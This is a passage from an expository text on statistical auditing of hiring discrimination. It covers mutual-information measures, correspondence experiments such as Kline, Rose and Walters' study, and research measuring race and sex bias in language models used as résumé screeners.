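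Covariates that determine each other cause a different problem. If each neighbourhood has one school and every applicant attended the local one, whichever of the two the auditor adds first is credited with the whole change in conditional mutual information, and removing either one from the full set changes nothing. It is safer to remove related covariates together and then put each one back alone. Averaging over all orders, as Asemota and Hooker did, would split the change equally between school and neighbourhood, even if the employer had looked at only one of them.

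The auditor also has to judge whether a change could be due to chance. Both values come from the same people, so their errors are related. In Huang and Hooker's proxy test, the standard formula treats the two regressions as independent. None of the 34 Illinois insurers had a significant change under that formula, but all 34 did under the correct one. An auditor who removes covariates can account for the related errors by resampling applicants and recalculating both values each time.

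### Reading the figures together

| Parity gap | Does X predict A closely? | Upper limit on the conditional gap | Value given only justified covariates | Explanation the figures support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or large | No | Small, including in each large stratum | Small | Equal treatment of people with the same justified covariates |
| Large | Yes | Large | Larger | Covariates stand in for the attribute, and the small value is no evidence of equal treatment |
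| Large | Yes or no | Small | Larger | Unjustified covariates carry the difference |
| Large | Yes or no | Zero, for a model whose inputs are all in X | Larger if an input is unjustified | The zero follows from how the auditor chose X |
| Small or large | No | Small on average, large in some strata | Large in those strata | Averaging hides unequal treatment of some people |
| Small or large | No | Large | Uncertain | The sample is too small |
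| Small | Yes | Large, or impossible to calculate | Larger | Opposite effects cancel overall, and a proxy hides them within strata |

In the first row, a small value is good evidence of equal treatment. The parity gap can still be large, as it was at the shipyard, because the groups may differ in covariates that the decision-maker is entitled to use. The hotel belongs in the second row, and the courier company belongs in the third unless it can justify using neighbourhood.

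Each row gives the most likely explanation, and more than one can apply. A hiring file might contain a strong proxy, an unjustified requirement and too few people. The figures come from the records, so they can't reveal a factor the records omit. If nobody recorded ability, the firm that penalised able women after a test that was harder on women would look much like the first row.

### Paired applications

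Researchers can avoid hidden factors by creating the applications themselves. In a paired-application study, also called a correspondence experiment, they send an employer applications that are alike except for a signal of the protected attribute, usually the name. They assign the names at random, so the rest of the application cannot predict the group. H(A|X) is then at its maximum and both groups are present at every X.

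Kline, Rose and Walters report one of the largest of these studies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively white name on one application in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days.

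That gap is almost certainly not due to chance, yet it corresponds to a mutual information of only about 0.0003 nats. An audit that tolerated anything below 0.00125 nats would pass these employers as a group. Individual companies differed widely, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method in which at most about one in 20 flagged companies should be flagged wrongly.

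The average gap in contact rates between men and women was close to zero, but the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, as some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If every company contacted 24% of applicants, the mutual information between sex and being contacted would be near zero with nothing held fixed and about 0.0005 nats with the company held fixed.

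Gaps can differ just as much between kinds of job. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications from new graduates that they had sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management and 1.7 points below in office support. The squared gap is about nine times as large in management, before allowing for different callback rates.

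### Testing language models as screeners

Paired tests suit language models because a researcher can show a model both versions of an application without anyone noticing the resemblance. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

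GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 points more often than for Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training methods caused it. With only one model from 2023, the evidence for a change over time is weak, but the results show that the direction of bias depends on the model.

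The net gap also understates how often a name mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, of which 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for 15% of pairs. If each pair is its own stratum, every pair with different answers contributes 0.693 nats, so GPT-3.5-turbo's estimated value, averaged over all pairs, is 0.040 nats. If nothing were held fixed and half of the applicants were accepted, a 2.12-point gap would give about 0.0002 nats. Some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than from race, which a researcher could test by running pairs in which both names are white.

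Another study found a sex bias in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Testing a model on one kind of decision therefore can't show that it is unbiased in another.

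The versions also differed in wording, with phrases such as "technical lead" in the male ones and "people manager" in the female ones. In a check on 300 résumés with the wording held equal, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of four acting as a senior expert. The male wording raised it in all eight cases. How much of the gap counts as an effect of sex depends on whether the wording is treated as part of the signal or as a separate covariate.

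### What paired applications miss

A paired test cannot detect discrimination that is already built into the rest of the file. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, call such tests a conservative measure of disparate impact. They imagine a model that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. Changing the name could not affect its scores, so the model would pass even if it marked down everyone who had attended a women's college. The courier company would also pass, because it considers only skill and address.

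Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, measured what an ordinary paired test leaves out. They asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés:

- Set A had white names, and work experience typical of white applicants.
- Set B had Black names and the same work experience as set A.
- Set C had Black names, and the work experience that Black applicants would have after the discrimination an earlier study had found.

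An ordinary paired test measures the difference between sets A and B, which was small and not significant. Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A, even though they knew how the difference in experience had arisen. Only the comparison of A with B holds work experience fixed, so switching to the comparison of A with C is a controlled version of removing work experience as a covariate.

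Kline and colleagues add that paired tests may miss bias that appears only later in hiring, or only among applicants with other levels of qualification. Their study covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether the employer made contact, so it would miss a company that contacted everyone equally but discriminated at the interview.

A researcher who can run the model freely can also give it realistic applicants, whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in the population. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés from American survey data for this purpose. They split each model's gap into a part that passes through education and experience, a part that passes through name and home state, and a direct remainder. In 6 of 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled, leaving an overall gap near zero. In 53 cases, the qualifications and the name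 or state both had significant effects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of sorting features into legitimate and illegitimate is only one plausible choice.

They also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the protected attribute, and take this to mean that the models inferred it. But a model that sees only the résumé cannot respond to anything else, so the direct effect should be zero once everything in the résumé is held fixed. The reported effect more likely arises because the method merges variables with many values into broad categories. If it does this with first names, the categories lose some of the information in each name, and the influence of that information is counted as a direct effect. Without merging, though, there would be hardly any men and women with the same first name to compare.
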